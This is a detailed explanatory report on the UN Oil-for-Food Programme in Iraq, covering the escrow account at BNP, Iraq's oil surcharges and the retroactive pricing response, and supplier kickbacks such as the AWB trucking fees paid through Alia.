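| Ministry of Defence | $1.4 billion |
| Ministry of Industry | $44 million |
| Offices of the President and Vice President | $29 million |
| Ministry of Military Industrialization | $19 million |

The total was about five percent of all goods bought under the Programme. The inquiry did not name the recipients of the remaining $400 million or so. Besides vehicles, the diverted goods included spare parts, excavators, forklifts and other heavy machinery. The agriculture ministry regularly bought goods for the defence ministry. One commonly diverted truck was a model used to pull artillery. Other goods had no military purpose, such as the machines that dug up date palms for replanting at presidential palaces.

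The methods of concealment were simple. Agriculture officials said they had worried at first about getting caught, then realised that the UN did not know what they were doing. If an observer asked about a missing vehicle, officials told the observer they had lent it to another ministry for a few days. Ahmed Murtada Ahmed Al-Khalil, the former transport minister, said that when the UN wanted to see a vehicle, the ministry that had bought it would make an excuse to delay the inspection, borrow the vehicle back and return it afterwards.

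This trick depended on advance warning. If observers could have arrived unannounced, as UNSCOM's inspectors had, the ministry would have had no time to fetch the truck. The observers would still have needed to know which truck to look for, and a single visit would not have shown who used it the following week. But even a few surprise visits would have made diversion riskier for officials who were already nervous about it.

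Some goods imported under the Programme may later have left Iraq. Other countries reported importing about $286 million of non-oil goods from Iraq between 1996 and 2002, including cotton yarn, which Iraq was not known to produce. Former Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan denied that the government had a policy of reselling Programme goods, but said individuals might have stolen and sold some. The inquiry could not determine how many of the exports, if any, had entered Iraq under the Programme.

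## How did the escrow account restrict what Iraq could do with its oil money?

The escrow account kept $64.2 billion of oil money out of the Iraqi government's hands, and the government could spend its share only on approved contracts. But nobody could tell from the account whether a buyer or supplier was also paying Iraq outside it.

### From the oil buyer to the supplier

The account was at the New York branch of Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP), a French bank that became BNP Paribas after a merger in 2000. A company that wanted Iraqi oil signed a contract with Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization. Once the UN had approved the contract, the company had a bank open a letter of credit.

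The letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay against specified documents, named the UN as the party to be paid. BNP New York confirmed letters from other banks, promising to pay if the issuing bank failed to. Once the tanker was loaded and the papers were in order, the money went into the UN account.

The UN then divided it by fixed shares. The money for central and southern Iraq stayed at BNP, and most of the rest went to separate accounts at the American bank JP Morgan. In December 2000 the Security Council cut the share for war compensation from 30 to 25 percent, which left more for goods. A $10 million cargo would have been divided like this:

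| Purpose | Original share | Amount | Later share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods for central and southern Iraq | About 53% | $5.3 million | 59% | $5.9 million |
| Relief in the Kurdish north | 13% | $1.3 million | 13% | $1.3 million |
| Compensation for victims of the invasion of Kuwait | 30% | $3.0 million | 25% | $2.5 million |
| UN administration | 2.2% | $220,000 | 2.2% | $220,000 |
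| Weapons inspection | 0.8% | $80,000 | 0.8% | $80,000 |

The original shares add up to only 99 percent because the UN also set aside $10 million every ninety days to repay frozen Iraqi assets. That came to 1 percent of sales when Iraq could sell $2 billion of oil per phase.

When Iraq bought goods, BNP opened a second letter of credit, this time in favour of the supplier. The account had to hold enough money to cover it, and the UN could not invest that money elsewhere while the letter was outstanding. BNP paid the supplier once an inspection agent had authenticated the goods.

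### What the account could and could not control

Iraq could not use the money in the escrow account to pay soldiers or arms smugglers, because the bank required a UN approval letter before it would pay. Iraq could still misuse the goods it bought, as it did by using trucks for the military, but only goods the UN had approved. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no fault with how the bank, BNP, received the oil money, managed the account or paid for goods.

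However, the bank could check only that a payment matched its documents. If Iraq sold a million barrels for 50 cents a barrel less than they were worth, the account would receive $500,000 too little, and the buyer could secretly pass part of the difference to Iraq. The contract, the letter of credit and the deposit would still agree. Iraq collected surcharges from oil buyers this way, and it collected kickbacks from suppliers by having them overcharge the account.

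The account also provided no cash for Iraq's ministries. In the north, seven of the nine UN agencies received monthly cash advances. In the rest of the country, the account paid for imports, but the ministries had to find their own money for drivers, warehouses and installation. Iraq cited this shortage when it began to demand fees from suppliers. The complaint had some basis, since imported equipment such as pumps had to be transported and installed. But the government could print dinars to pay its own workers, and it eventually demanded about 10 percent of a contract's value, regardless of what the local work cost.

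### BNP's conflict of interest

BNP's agreement with the UN also let the bank itself issue letters of credit to companies buying Iraqi oil. Its branches and subsidiaries issued 72 percent of the oil letters, worth nearly $46 billion, and its Geneva offices accounted for about 40 percent of the total value. BNP therefore served both the UN, which was supposed to know who was buying the oil, and oil traders who often wanted to stay anonymous.

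Many of the official buyers were small companies that could not finance a cargo or charter a tanker, so a larger trader would arrange the letter of credit and take the oil. BNP's Geneva staff described this as routine in the oil business. The arrangement could be innocent, but it could also distance the trader from an illegal payment by the company named on the contract. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that outside parties financed at least three-quarters of the letters of credit while Iraq was demanding surcharges.

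In one case, Iraq allocated nine million barrels jointly to Russia's Communist Party and a Russian organisation called ACTEC. UN records showed ACTEC as the party behind all three letters of credit, but BNP Geneva's records showed that the Swiss-based trader Glencore had ordered two of them and a company related to ACTEC had ordered the third. For one letter, Glencore told the bank three times to keep its name out of the correspondence. ACTEC gave up its rights to the oil and the proceeds, and the bank signed the ownership documents over to Glencore. After BNP credited the UN account, ACTEC paid $1.19 million in cash at the Iraqi embassy in Moscow in May and June 2002. Iraq recorded the payments as surcharges on the same contract.

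The second case involved BNP New York, which held the UN account. In February 2001 a Romanian company, Bulf Drilling, signed a contract for two million barrels. Its American representative, Midway, gave the oil company Texaco control of the financing and the oil. At Texaco's request, the bank opened two letters of credit in Bulf's name. Iraqi records show $490,790 in surcharges on the contract, although Bulf had given Texaco the written assurance it asked for that nobody had paid any. The surcharges did not pass through BNP New York, but its staff knew that Texaco was the real purchaser and did not seek UN approval for the arrangement.

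The sales contracts barred a buyer from assigning its rights without the 661 Committee's approval, and BNP's agreement barred the bank from transferring letters of credit. The inquiry concluded that BNP had violated both the terms and the spirit of its agreement in the Glencore case. Its reasoning about the terms was not entirely clear, since it conceded that Glencore's involvement was not strictly an assignment or transfer of the letter of credit. The stronger argument is that the agreement incorporated Resolution 986, which required transparency in each oil sale, and that BNP had helped conceal the real buyer.

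### Fees, suspicious payments and the bank's reply

BNP earned an estimated $173 million from the Programme.

| Service | Estimated fees |
|---|---|
| Issuing letters of credit for goods | $84 million |
| Checking documents and paying on oil letters of credit | $52 million |
| Issuing oil letters of credit | $30 million |
| Confirming other banks' oil letters of credit | $7 million |

The inquiry considered the amounts fair. Only the $30 million came from the work that created the conflict, and that figure is a rough estimate based on an average rate from a sample of files. BNP also had a commercial reason to keep the traders happy, because many were long-standing clients whose business would outlast the Programme.

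About $10 million of the $229 million that Iraq collected in surcharges passed through customers' accounts at BNP. The Independent Inquiry Committee had no evidence that the bank knew what these payments were. But its staff in Geneva and New York had heard about Iraq's demands at the time, and the bank set no special policy for checking payments. Geneva staff could not name any payment request that the bank had refused.

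Some transactions should have raised questions. Fenar, a new company with an account at BNP Geneva, received $6.2 million from the oil trader Taurus over fifteen months and sent about 95 percent of it to a company in Lebanon associated with the Iraqi regime. Alcon, another new company, did much the same with $8.6 million. The companies described the payments as loading and handling fees of up to 45 cents a barrel, but a banker who handled the accounts would have expected about 5 cents.

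BNP replied that it had met its obligations and had no wider duty to the UN. It argued that the 661 Committee had vetted the contract holders and that Swiss secrecy law kept its Geneva offices from sharing client information with New York. The inquiry answered that the Geneva offices could have informed the parent bank in Paris or asked clients for permission to disclose their names, as BNP later did for the investigators. The Swiss banking regulator did not dispute BNP's reading of the law. But Swiss secrecy law cannot explain the Texaco case, in which the New York branch dealt directly with the financing company.

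BNP's best argument was that the UN already knew about the traders. In February 2001 the oil overseers told the 661 Committee that Iraq was selling mainly to little-known intermediaries, who resold the oil to traders, who then sold it to the final users. The UN had also signed the agreement that allowed BNP to serve both sides. However, the overseers described a general pattern, while BNP knew which trader was behind a particular cargo. If the bank had disclosed the names, UN officials could have questioned those companies about surcharges. The committee might still have done nothing, because it could act only if all fifteen members agreed.

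### Unspent money and Iraq's influence over it

Large sums built up because the money arrived well before suppliers had earned it. UN investment guidelines limited deposits at any one bank to $150 million. The balance at BNP reached that limit by February 1997 and passed $1 billion by the end of the year. Suzanne Bishopric, the UN treasurer, warned repeatedly about the risk if BNP got into trouble, but Iraq opposed using other banks.

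Iraq could not withdraw its money, but in practice it had a say in where the UN kept it. UN lawyers advised in 1998 that the UN had to consult Iraq about a new bank but did not legally need its consent, though it should probably get that consent for political reasons. Iraq did not formally agree until December 2000. By May 2001 the UN had moved more than $2.5 billion and €1.2 billion to other banks. The UN also chose Deutsche Bank to share the work of issuing letters of credit, but dropped the plan after the bank's credit rating fell in October 2002.

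Iraq also influenced the currency of payment, asking in October 2000 to be paid in euros. Bishopric estimated that the change would cost the Programme about $260 million through lower interest and its effect on oil prices, not counting administrative and legal costs. The 661 Committee approved the request within the month. The euro then rose, and the accounts recorded a $2.2 billion gain, but the higher dollar cost of goods priced in euros offset about $1.6 billion of it.

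Interest brought in another $3.2 billion, more than twice the cost of administering relief. The Independent Inquiry Committee judged the returns good for such cautious investments. Still, because the money was divided among accounts, some had plenty while others ran short. In June 2002 the accounts at JP Morgan had $5.5 billion in the UN's investment pool, while falling oil income was holding up approved contracts for goods. Much of the $5.5 billion was probably meant for compensation or the north, so Iraq could not simply use it for its own orders.

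The UN itself did not always respect the division of the money between accounts. It charged the northern relief account $133 million for its agencies' administrative costs, and charged the account for central and southern Iraq another $179 million in fees for the agencies' work after the invasion. The 2.2 percent share for administration came to about $1.4 billion over the whole Programme, more than the total administrative cost of $1.2 billion.

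### What the auditors checked

The UN Board of Auditors, made up of the heads of three countries' national audit offices, audited the accounts and approved them without reservation every time. Its audits cost about $1 million in total. In 2001, at the height of the Programme's activity, four people spent four weeks on the year-end audit. After 1999 the board greatly reduced its checks on the pricing of oil and goods, and it could not give investigators a definite reason for this.

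The board did not test for fraud. Its officials said that even if they had known a contract was fraudulently overpriced, they would have checked only that the accounts recorded it at its full value. UN rules required the board to report wasteful or improper spending even when the bookkeeping was correct, so the Independent Inquiry Committee had good grounds for criticising this approach. Secret payments would not have appeared in the UN's own books, but a wider audit might have found prices that were hard to explain. The board refused to show investigators its working papers, so they could not establish how it had assessed the risks. More generally, the Independent Inquiry Committee blamed the UN's weak auditing on too little money, too few professional staff and a lack of independence from managers.

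### Where the money went

When the Council ended the sanctions in May 2003, the account still held billions of dollars. Over the next two years the UN transferred $9.2 billion to the Development Fund for Iraq, which the occupation government initially controlled. With interest and currency gains, the Programme's recorded income came to $69.6 billion, divided as follows by the end of 2004:

| Use | Amount |
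|---|---|
| Humanitarian goods and oil-industry parts | $38.5 billion |
| War compensation | $18.0 billion |
| Administration | $1.2 billion |
| Other costs, including weapons inspections and pipeline fees | $2.0 billion |
| Transfers to the Development Fund for Iraq | $9.2 billion |
| Remaining balance | $0.7 billion |

The figure for goods includes $2.9 billion for orders that suppliers had not yet delivered. It also includes $2.5 billion of food, medicine and oil-industry parts that Iraq's government bought and the UN counted towards the north's share. This explains why some totals for the north are about $2.2 billion and others are nearly $5 billion.

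## How did Iraq take illegal surcharges on oil, and did retroactive pricing stop them?

Between September 2000 and the autumn of 2002, Iraq collected $229 million in surcharges from buyers of underpriced oil. In October 2001 the United States and Britain began withholding approval of the price until tankers had loaded the oil. This practice, called retroactive pricing, made surcharges unprofitable, and Iraq dropped them eleven months later. But oil sales had fallen sharply by then, and more than $2 billion of approved relief contracts lacked funding.

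### How the committee approved a price

The 661 Committee approved a pricing formula rather than a fixed price because the value of oil changes daily. The formula took the market price of a standard crude at the oil's destination, such as West Texas Intermediate for the United States, and subtracted a discount that reflected the quality of Iraqi oil and the demand for it.

Towards the end of each month, Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization proposed pricing formulas for the next month. The oil overseers, who were oil-trade experts advising the committee, compared them with prices in trade publications and negotiated with the Iraqis by telephone. Once the committee had approved a formula, two overseers could approve any contract that used it, and the buyer could then send a tanker.

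A small error in the formula was worth a lot of money. Suppose a tanker loads two million barrels that a refiner will buy for $20.00 each. If the official price is $19.60, the escrow account receives $39.2 million, and the companies between Iraq and the refiner have $800,000 to share. Iraq can demand a surcharge of 25 cents a barrel, or $500,000, and still leave them $300,000.

Iraq's government gained from such a deal. If the $800,000 had reached the account, 59 percent of it, or $472,000, would have paid for approved goods for central and southern Iraq. Instead, the government got $500,000 that it could spend on anything. Much of the loss fell on the other users of the account, such as the Kurdish north and the victims of the invasion of Kuwait.

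Iraq could ask for a new formula when the market moved during the month. From December 2000 to July 2001 it asked nineteen times for a lower price and three times for a higher one.

The committee had also been short of oil overseers. Its rules called for at least four, but three of the original four had resigned by June 1999, and the United States and China could not agree on replacements. For more than a year the only overseer was Alexandre Kramar, a Russian economist who had less experience of selling crude oil than any of his former colleagues. The Council finally let the Secretary-General choose, and in August 2000 Annan appointed Michel Tellings of the Netherlands and Morten Buur-Jensen of Denmark.

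### Oil as a political favour

Iraq first used cheap oil to buy influence, and later to raise cash. In the Programme's first phase it sold to almost any company that could send a tanker. From the second phase its sales lists also included "special" allocations, which gave the recipient the right to buy oil. These went to politicians, journalists, political parties, campaigners against the sanctions, Benon Sevan and other people useful to Iraq. A former Iraqi official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that recipients did not have to do a specific favour, and that public support for Iraq was often enough. Iraq sometimes gave allocations to both the ruling party and the opposition in the same country. By 1998 a council under Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan was drawing up the lists, and Saddam Hussein approved them.

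The recipients' commissions often came from small companies that resold the oil to traders above the official price. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that Iraq had to underprice its oil by about $130 million to pay for these favours. This rough figure assumes an average commission of 10 cents a barrel on 1.3 billion barrels.

Before the sanctions Iraq had sold directly to refiners, and its standard sales contract still barred buyers from reselling the oil. That clause should have kept these middlemen out, but neither Iraq nor the overseers enforced it. When Italy asked in 1996 whether buyers could resell, the committee's chairman replied that Resolution 986 did not prohibit it. Enforcing the clause would have excluded most of the companies that later passed on surcharges, although a refiner could still have paid one itself.

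In November 1998 the trade newsletter *Platts Oilgram News* warned that low prices and unknown buyers could lead to secret payments to Iraq. Sevan's office sent the article to the overseers, and Kramar dismissed its allegations as "groundless". He later told investigators that he had learned about the article's author from David Chalmers, an American oilman who often pressed the overseers for lower prices. In 2005 American prosecutors charged Chalmers with taking part in a scheme to pay surcharges.

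### From ten cents to fifty and back

In August 2000 Iraq began asking buyers for 10 cents a barrel. Many had already signed their contracts for that phase and ignored the request. In early November Amer Rashid, the oil minister, asked Annan to authorise a payment of 1.5 euros a barrel, which would go to an account Iraq chose and cover the cost of running the oil industry. The United States, Britain and France rejected any payment outside the escrow account, and the committee took no action.

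By the end of November Iraq had made the surcharge compulsory and raised it to 50 cents. To leave buyers enough margin to pay it, Iraq proposed December prices that the overseers considered too low. Rashid had already tried to win over Tellings, who visited Iraq that month. Tellings recalled that Rashid asked for help with prices, suggested dinner with a senior official and added that "we don't forget our friends". Tellings took this as a bribe offer and declined.

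The committee rejected the December prices, and exports stopped for the first twelve days of the month. They resumed under a new formula, but many buyers stayed away because of the surcharge. In February 2001 the overseers estimated that since the start of December Iraq had sold at least 100 million barrels less than it could have, which had cost the Programme about $2.2 billion. The loss was nearly ten times what Iraq collected from surcharges in two years.

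In January 2001 Iraq lowered its demand to 30 cents a barrel for oil bound for North America and 25 cents for other destinations. Four traders with little previous direct access to Iraqi oil then financed about 61 percent of the purchases in the phase from December 2000 to July 2001.

| Trader | Share of purchases financed | Main companies named on the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Bayoil | 19% | Italtech (Italy) |
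| Taurus | 18% | Fenar and Alcon (Liechtenstein) |
| Vitol | 13% | Mastek (Malaysia) |
| Glencore | 12% | Glencore itself and Petrogaz (Switzerland) |

Companies from Liechtenstein bought more oil in that phase than companies from Russia. Iraq had put cash ahead of political loyalty.

Traders paid shell companies a premium above the official price, and those companies or other intermediaries paid the surcharges to Iraq. Contracts often stated that nobody had paid a surcharge, but one Bayoil agent admitted putting this statement into agreements he had fabricated afterwards. All four traders denied knowingly paying surcharges, but the Independent Inquiry Committee found that Taurus and Vitol had made some payments directly to Iraqi-controlled accounts.

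Iraq's oil marketing organisation recorded the surcharge on each cargo, expected payment within thirty days and normally refused to load more oil for a buyer who was behind on payments. Buyers paid $129 million into a bank in Jordan, $30 million into one in Lebanon and $61 million at Iraqi embassies. The embassy payments included almost $53 million in cash in Moscow, some of which Iraqi diplomats flew to Baghdad in diplomatic pouches.

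Iraq imposed surcharges on 169 companies, but 31 took their oil without paying any surcharge, and many others paid only part. Iraq received $229 million of the $263 million it demanded. The Independent Inquiry Committee matched more than 98 percent of the payments in Iraq's records with bank or embassy documents, so the total is reliable.

### Why the committee could not agree on a response

On 13 December 2000 all three overseers told the committee that Iraq was demanding surcharges. Tellings said some buyers had confirmed this in writing. Russia still opposed an American proposal to warn buyers, arguing that nobody had officially confirmed the demands. Britain replied that it would be "naive" to expect Iraq to officially confirm them. Two days later the overseers told buyers not to pay, so Russia had apparently given way.

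In February 2001 Buur-Jensen said that many of the new buyers had "no equipment beyond a fax machine and a telephone" and relied on traders to pay for the oil and ship it. Refiners were paying 20 to 50 cents above the official price, while the overseers thought a normal profit averaged no more than 5 cents. The prices did not prove that Iraq received the difference. But the French delegate reported that a reliable source had said all of Iraq's customers had to pay the surcharge, and a French trader had explained to French officials in Baghdad how he paid it.

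Members made several proposals, and none passed.

| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | United States: register buyers again, require proof of credit and experience, and charge them a fee | Russia, China and France objected |
| May and June 2001 | Britain and France: have the Secretary-General set standards for buyers | The proposals became part of the "smart sanctions" talks and never reached a vote |
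| August and September 2001 | Britain: approve prices for ten days at a time, later changed to fifteen | Russia and China objected to the ten-day period, and Russia would not accept fifteen |
| Mid-2002 | Britain: offer advance prices to established companies that committed to load the oil they had contracted for | Several permanent members had concerns, and China thought the plan too strict |

In March 2001, Russia mainly argued that the committee had no evidence of a violation. That was hard to maintain after the overseers' reports and the French delegate's account. Russian companies, some state-owned, were the largest buyers of Iraqi oil, but Russia did not tell the committee that it had asked them about surcharges.

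Russia's legal argument was better. It said the committee's task was to ensure a fair price for the oil, and that the overseers had no authority to monitor companies' profits. It added that the sanctions "were not against companies, but against Iraq". But if middlemen could immediately resell the oil for 40 cents more, the official price was probably not fair. In September 2001 the Council did allow the overseers to report the size of the premium every week.

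France was less consistent. It first objected that the American plan would interfere in Iraq's oil trade, contrary to the committee's procedures. It then said it could support the plan's "spirit", but only as part of a wider agreement that also dealt with the contracts on hold. The American holds on relief goods gave France a reason to withhold its help on surcharges.

Governments could have removed suspect companies without the committee's consent, because each government nominated its own buyers. India nominated only companies with refineries. A French official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Britain had registered 100 of the 735 approved buyers, many of them under the names of unknown individuals. British officials said they could not remove a company without evidence of wrongdoing. Britain was therefore asking the UN to apply stricter standards than its own.

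### Pricing after loading

In October 2001 the United States and Britain adopted an idea from one of the overseers. When Iraq proposed its prices for a month, they held the proposal until the month ended, though tankers could still load in the meantime. The two governments then approved the prices only if they matched what the oil had been worth.

The United States and Britain could impose retroactive pricing because each month's oil price needed the consent of all fifteen committee members. Russia had used the same rule to block each reform they proposed. Russia and China protested, but could not approve a price without American and British consent. The United States and Britain first applied retroactive pricing to oil for Europe and the United States, and extended it to the Far East in May 2002.

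Retroactive pricing would remove most of the margin on the two-million-barrel cargo. Suppose the committee sets a final price of $19.95 a barrel, which allows a normal profit of 5 cents a barrel.

| | Price set before loading | Price set after loading |
|---|---|---|
| Refiner pays | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Escrow account receives | $39.2 million | $39.9 million |
| Margin for the companies in between | $800,000 | $100,000 |
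| Surcharge of 25 cents a barrel | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Result after the surcharge | Profit of $300,000 | Loss of $400,000 |

Honest buyers also faced a new risk. If the committee settled on $20.05, the companies would lose $100,000 without having paid Iraq anything. In a complaint that the United Nations (2002) circulated, Iraq wrote that some buyers had suffered "huge losses" and that others hesitated to load oil.

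The gap between Iraqi and market prices narrowed under retroactive pricing. The Independent Inquiry Committee compared Iraqi oil sold in North America with Mars, a similar crude. Iraqi oil was more than $4 a barrel cheaper in April 2001, but the difference later fell to as little as $1 to $2. Surcharges explain only a small part of either gap. Iraqi oil was also cheaper because its quality had reportedly declined, its supply was unpredictable, and traders and holders of allocations wanted their own profits.

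Iraq lowered the surcharge to 15 cents in early 2002 but did not drop it. Contract holders did not have to load the oil, so they left it in Iraq when traders refused to pay a premium of 30 to 45 cents. By early October 2002, according to the United Nations, the overseers had approved contracts for 427.5 million barrels in the current phase, but buyers had shipped only 129.1 million.

### What the dispute cost

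Average exports under the Programme fell from 1.71 million barrels a day in 2001 to 1.27 million in 2002, according to the industry newsletter Middle East Economic Survey (MEES) in *Iraqi Oil Exports Under UN Program Down To 1.27Mn B/D In 2002* (2003). Annual sales therefore fell by about a quarter, from about 620 million barrels to about 460 million.

Iraq's stoppages account for little of that fall. Iraq suspended exports for thirty days in the first half of 2002, which cost more than $1.2 billion, according to a UN statement archived by Global Policy Forum (2002), a group that monitors the UN. But it had also stopped them for about five weeks in 2001, in protest at the "smart sanctions" plan. Excluding both stoppages, average exports fell from about 1.9 million barrels a day to 1.4 million. This drop of half a million barrels a day matches Iraq's estimate of its losses. Sales outside the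 Programme also rose in 2002, but by far too little to explain the drop.

The effect on relief was serious. The United Nations (2003) put oil revenue for 2002 at about $11.1 billion, or roughly $24 a barrel. At that price, 160 million more barrels would have brought in $3.8 billion, of which 72 percent, or about $2.8 billion, would have gone to relief. Iraq could sell the oil later, but suppliers needed payment in 2002. According to United Nations updates, the sectors short of money in August included electricity ($386 million), food ($375 million) and health ($166 million), and in September approved contracts worth $2.32 billion lacked funds.

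Sevan had complained as early as February that the policy was sharply reducing sales and relief funds, according to MEES's *UNs Sevan Says Retroactive Pricing Cutting Oil-For-Food Proceeds* (2002). In May he blamed retroactive pricing combined with the excessive premiums that contract holders demanded, according to Global Policy Forum's summary of his statement. Russia and China blamed the pricing policy, while the United States and Britain blamed Iraq for keeping the surcharge.

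The events of September 2002 support the American and British view. In August Russia told the committee that Iraq would abolish surcharges if the committee ended retroactive pricing and gave Iraq's oil industry cash. This conceded that the surcharges existed, although Russian officials later told the inquiry that evidence was lacking. Iraq dropped the surcharge in September, while retroactive pricing remained in force. RFE/RL reported that exports then rose from less than a million barrels a day to 1.9 million in a single week. They reached about 3 million in mid-October. Some of this was probably oil that buyers had put off loading until the surcharge ended. Still, the recovery shows that Iraq could sell large amounts of oil under retroactive pricing once it stopped demanding secret payments.

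Iraq's oil marketing organisation later reported that falling exports had forced the government to cancel the surcharge. Retroactive pricing therefore worked, but only by reducing the oil sales that paid for relief. Iraq could have avoided this loss by dropping the surcharge earlier. Russia could have accepted stricter standards for buyers or shorter pricing periods, which might have limited surcharges while reducing exports less.

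The United States and Britain kept retroactive pricing until the Programme ended in 2003, so buyers still had to load oil without knowing the price. Stopping the surcharge was no longer a reason for the policy. Dawn's *US, UK move goalposts on Iraq oil*, citing a trade newsletter, reported that the two governments now wanted to remove small trading firms from the market and make Iraq sell directly to American and British companies.

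## How did kickbacks get through when every contract was read?

Iraq took about $1.55 billion in kickbacks from suppliers of goods, nearly seven times what it collected in oil surcharges. Suppliers recovered the money by charging the escrow account higher prices. The American and British officials who read the contracts were looking mainly for goods that could be used for weapons. The UN's customs experts did not think they could reject a contract over its price, and the 661 Committee never agreed on a response. Surcharges ended in 2002, but the kickbacks continued until the invasion in March 2003.

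### The transport fee and the ten percent

In June 1999 Iraq began charging suppliers for moving goods inland from the port of Umm Qasr. Iraq should have paid for this itself, and it never asked the UN to cover the cost from the escrow account. Instead, contracts promised delivery on terms such as "CIF all Iraqi Governorates", meaning the price included cost, insurance and freight to every province. The supplier then paid a transport fee to Iraq's State Company for Water Transport or to a front company abroad. The fee started at about $12 a tonne and rose to $25 or more by the second half of 2000.

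On 3 August 2000 Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan ordered every ministry to collect a further payment on all goods, whatever their route into Iraq. His memorandum said they could call it "After Sales Services" or anything else that suited the contract. The rate was 2 to 5 percent for food and medicine and 5 to 10 percent for other goods. In October the leadership raised the minimum to 10 percent and called anything higher "commendable", and some fees reached 30 percent.

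Suppose a company wins a tender to sell water pumps for $1,000,000. The ministry then tells the company about the fee, and the two send the UN a contract for $1,100,000. The company also signs a side letter, which the UN does not see, promising to pay Iraq $100,000. After the pumps arrive, the company receives the full $1,100,000 from the escrow account. It keeps its original price of $1,000,000, and the other $100,000 goes to an account that Iraq controls.

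The kickback came out of the money for central and southern Iraq, so it did not make Iraq richer. The government gave up $100,000 worth of goods for $100,000 in cash it could spend freely.

Most suppliers had to pay the kickbacks before their goods entered Iraq, but the escrow account paid them only afterwards, so they were in effect lending Iraq the money. Iraqi officials would not let goods be unloaded if the supplier had not paid, so shipping companies checked that the fees were settled before setting out. The money went to banks in Jordan and Lebanon, to front companies and embassies, or to officials in cash. Ministries reported the payments they expected and received, and the figures eventually reached Saddam Hussein's office.

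Ministries could hide the fee in the price of each item, or list it as a training cost or a performance bond. The price of services was especially easy to inflate. One Iraqi official explained that a project with three stages could appear in the contract as a costlier one with four. The oil ministry was less inclined to charge high kickback rates. Its minister feared corruption among his staff, and the ministry worried that poor spare parts would reduce oil production and therefore Iraq's illegal income.

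### The Australian Wheat Board and Alia

The Programme's largest supplier was AWB Ltd, the successor to the Australian Wheat Board. It paid more than $221.7 million in "trucking fees" to Alia, a Jordanian company partly owned by Iraq's transport ministry. Alia did not truck the wheat and, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee, passed the payments on to the Iraqi government.

In February 2001 AWB sent a fax to the director of Iraq's grain board about a sale of 500,000 tonnes. AWB would pay $14 a tonne towards transport before a ship reached Umm Qasr, and another $31 "within 1 week of receipt of UN payment". At $45 a tonne, the fees on the whole sale would have come to $22.5 million.

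That May the grain board told AWB to pay Alia the transport charges, and said AWB's ships could unload once it had paid. AWB's files also contained invoices that the State Company for Water Transport had sent to Alia, some on the transport ministry's letterhead.

An Iraqi record from June 2002 shows where the money went for one ship, the "Bei Hai", which carried 41,759 tonnes of wheat. AWB received about $10.5 million from the escrow account, or $251 a tonne, and paid Alia $2.257 million, or $54 a tonne. Alia kept about $10,000 and forwarded the rest, which Iraq divided as follows:

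| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Finance ministry, as a service fee | $977,000 |
| Finance ministry, as an "additional" amount | $527,000 |
| Land transport | $407,000 |
| Ports | $90,000 |
| Insurance, shipping agents, the state grain company and others | $246,000 |

The "trucking fee" on the wheat was $54 a tonne, of which less than $10 was for land transport. Two-thirds went to the finance ministry, which had no part in moving the wheat. The total included a service fee of about 10 percent of the value of the shipment, so Iraq had added its general kickback to the transport charge.

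AWB told investigators that the grain board had set the fees and described them as payment for real trucking. AWB denied knowing that Iraq partly owned Alia, that Alia did no trucking, or that the money went to the Iraqi government. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no evidence that AWB knew about the ownership or that the incriminating documents had reached its senior managers. But the committee concluded that some employees had seen facts "strongly suggesting" that the payments benefited Iraq. At a meeting in October 2005, AWB's representatives conceded only that it was "debatable" whether its employees should have known.

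One undated telex is hard to reconcile with the trucking fees being innocent. In it, an AWB employee in Baghdad told Alia to send messages about the fees to employees' home fax machines and not to AWB's office. This employee, at least, apparently wanted to keep the subject out of the company's records, though the telex does not show whom the employee wanted to hide it from.

The Thai company Chaiyaporn Rice, the fourth-largest supplier, also paid Alia. It said the original fee of $12 to $15 a tonne had probably matched the real cost of trucking. It later paid between $45 and $71 a tonne. One of its representatives attributed the increase to greed and suggested that Iraq wanted the money for other purposes. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that Chaiyaporn paid $42.8 million in kickbacks. Chaiyaporn said Iraq had compelled it to pay.

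### Warnings from 1997 to 2001

The first public warning came in November 1997, before Iraq had a formal kickback policy, when the London newspaper *Al-Hayat* reported that Iraqi agents were demanding up to 10 percent from companies that wanted to sell medicine. Two years later a Japanese company told its government that Ramadan's office was seeking 10 percent. In March 2000 the United States told the Security Council that kickbacks were among several "well documented" abuses. No other member took up the point, and an American official later said that the evidence at the time had been largely anecdotal.

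Iraq's demands for kickbacks were hardly secret by the end of 2000. At a Baghdad trade fair in November, Iraq's trade minister, Mohammed Mehdi Saleh, openly asked companies to pay 10 percent into accounts abroad. French officials told him this was illegal and warned the French exhibitors. On 13 December, Britain raised an alleged 3 percent "import tax" at the 661 Committee, the first time a formal meeting had discussed kickbacks, but France did not mention the trade fair.

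The Office of the Iraq Programme also withheld what it knew. In February 2001 the United States asked what information it had about kickbacks. Farid Zarif replied for the office that no mission had made a formal complaint. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that the office had already received complaints, including written ones. In March Britain asked the office to report what it learned from informal contacts with companies, as the oil overseers did on surcharges. Russia replied that the office could not investigate the allegations, and France said the office had already stated that any report would be "thin". No substantive report followed.

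That month the United States proposed four inexpensive measures. The committee would write to governments asking them to warn their companies that kickbacks were illegal, and the letter would say that violators would get no more contracts. The committee would also print the prohibition in its approval letters and issue a press release. The office would repeat the warning in its briefings and on its website.

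The committee discussed the proposals briefly at two informal meetings. France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions, and the records contain no later reply from either. A French official told investigators that France had supported the plan.

Felicity Johnston, the UN's chief customs expert, objected that most contracts included some payment for inland transport to companies that might have links to the Iraqi government. The American letter would have prohibited these payments, but she understood that the UN's lawyers allowed them. She warned that if the committee sent the letter unchanged, imports of food and other goods "might well come to a halt". The committee therefore knew about the transport payments in April 2001, two years before they stopped. It could have allowed a reasonable charge for real trucking and required suppliers to identify who received it, but it adopted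 none of the American proposals, including those that did not affect transport.

### Fifteen contracts and seventy price reports

On 9 April 2001 Britain sent the Office of the Iraq Programme a list of fifteen contracts with "unusual payment/service clauses" that might conceal kickbacks. Six openly included fees for after-sales service. In another, the supplier had explained that a charge for production costs was "in essence" a surcharge. Britain was surprised that the office had circulated the contracts. But Britain had let most of them through because Iraq needed the goods, and had held the others for only about a day.

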